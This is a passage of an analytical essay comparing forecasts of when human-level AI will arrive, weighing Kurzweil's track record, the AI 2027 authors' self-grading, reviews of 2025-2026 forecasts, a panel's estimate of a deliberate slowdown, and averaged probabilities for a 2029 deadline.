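In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning they came true within a year or two, for a success rate of 86%. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to assess 172 predictions from the same book. They rated just over 40% as true or weakly true. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them false.

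Armstrong's figures deserve more weight, because his assessors had no stake in the result. Kurzweil was grading himself, and his predictions are often vague enough that the grade depends on how generous the reader is. Some of his misses were about habits rather than technology. For example, he expected people to create most text by dictation in 2009, but most people preferred to type even though the software existed.

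The 2029 forecast comes from the same book and looks ten years further ahead than the weaker set of predictions, which is a good reason not to accept the date on Kurzweil's authority. His record is less useful for judging whether the date is right, because the evidence from 2026 is far more direct than his average score on predictions about clothing, schools and telephones.

### How recent forecasts have done

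Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in more detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The end of 2027 was then 33 months away. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 51 months and end in mid-2029. But the authors expected growth in computing and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they put the end at mid-2030, close enough to Kurzweil's deadline that a small change in pace could move the forecast from one side of it to the other.

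The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters' estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what they had predicted. This measure mattered most because the scenario depends on that feedback. By November the forecasters thought the speed-up was ahead of the scenario. Since their estimate went from far behind to ahead in under a year, the speed-up is probably hard to measure, and some of the change may be error.

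Forecasters did better on other measures in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of their predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that respondents expected a score of 88% on a standard programming benchmark, and the best model scored 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company heads were slightly too optimistic. Expecting whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

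| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached by spring 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

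The last row is the strongest evidence against the surveys. Todd's example is the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's AI appears to have solved it in September 2026, and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven by 2027.

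Todd's scoring has limits. He had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some stake in the result, though he reports his own misses. Progress was unusually fast in this period, which makes any forecaster who predicted rapid progress look good. Nearly all the surprises were in things that are easy to measure, such as mathematics, programming and sales. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this time, and Todd agrees that they were right. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tasks that are easy to check, but a weaker one for tasks that require judgement or long experience in a job.

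### The chance of a deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments could also choose to slow AI down. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, December 2026) reports the results of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate limits, voluntary or imposed, would delay TED-AI by at least a year.

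The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%, mainly because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too. They thought a long slowdown would need government action, which would be more likely after an AI-caused catastrophe.

Oscar added these delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. He assumed a slowdown is equally likely whether AI arrives early or late, but he suspects a later arrival would give governments more time to act.

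A one-year delay affects the 2029 forecast only if human-level AI would otherwise have arrived during 2029. If someone gives a 10% chance to arrival that year, a 19% chance of a one-year delay lowers the chance of meeting the deadline by 0.19 × 10%, or about 2 percentage points. For someone who gives it a 40% chance, the reduction is almost 8 points. Longer delays would increase both figures.

### Combining forecasts under two standards

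Averaging each group's estimate of the chance that AI will meet the same standard by the same deadline works better than averaging their dates. The midpoint between 2028 and 2050 is 2039, a year that few people on either side would choose. Averaging the chances does require estimating some answers that the groups never gave.

In this example, the loose standard is an AI that can do nearly any mental task an educated adult can, at any price. The strict standard is LEAP's. The inputs are:

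- AI Futures Project: Oscar gives an illustration in which TED-AI has a 60% chance by the end of 2028 after allowing for a slowdown. Assume this rises to 75% a year later, and use that for the loose standard. For the strict one, use the 60%, which leaves a year to cut the price, release the AI and convince the panel.
- Metaculus: use the 42% for general AI as the loose figure. Its tests are much narrower than LEAP's, so assume that only half of that chance also meets the strict standard.
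- LEAP experts: use 5% for the strict standard. Assume 15% for the loose one, since it has no price limit and needs no vote.

| Source | Loose standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 60% |
| Metaculus | 42% | 21% |
| LEAP experts | 15% | 5% |
| Equal average | 44% | 29% |

The average depends more on which forecasts are trusted than on which standard is used, though changing the standard moves it by 15 percentage points. Under the loose standard, relying only on the AI Futures Project gives 75%, while relying only on LEAP's experts gives 15%. Counting the AI Futures Project twice raises the average to 52% under the loose standard and 37% under the stricter one, while counting LEAP twice lowers these averages to 37% and 23%.
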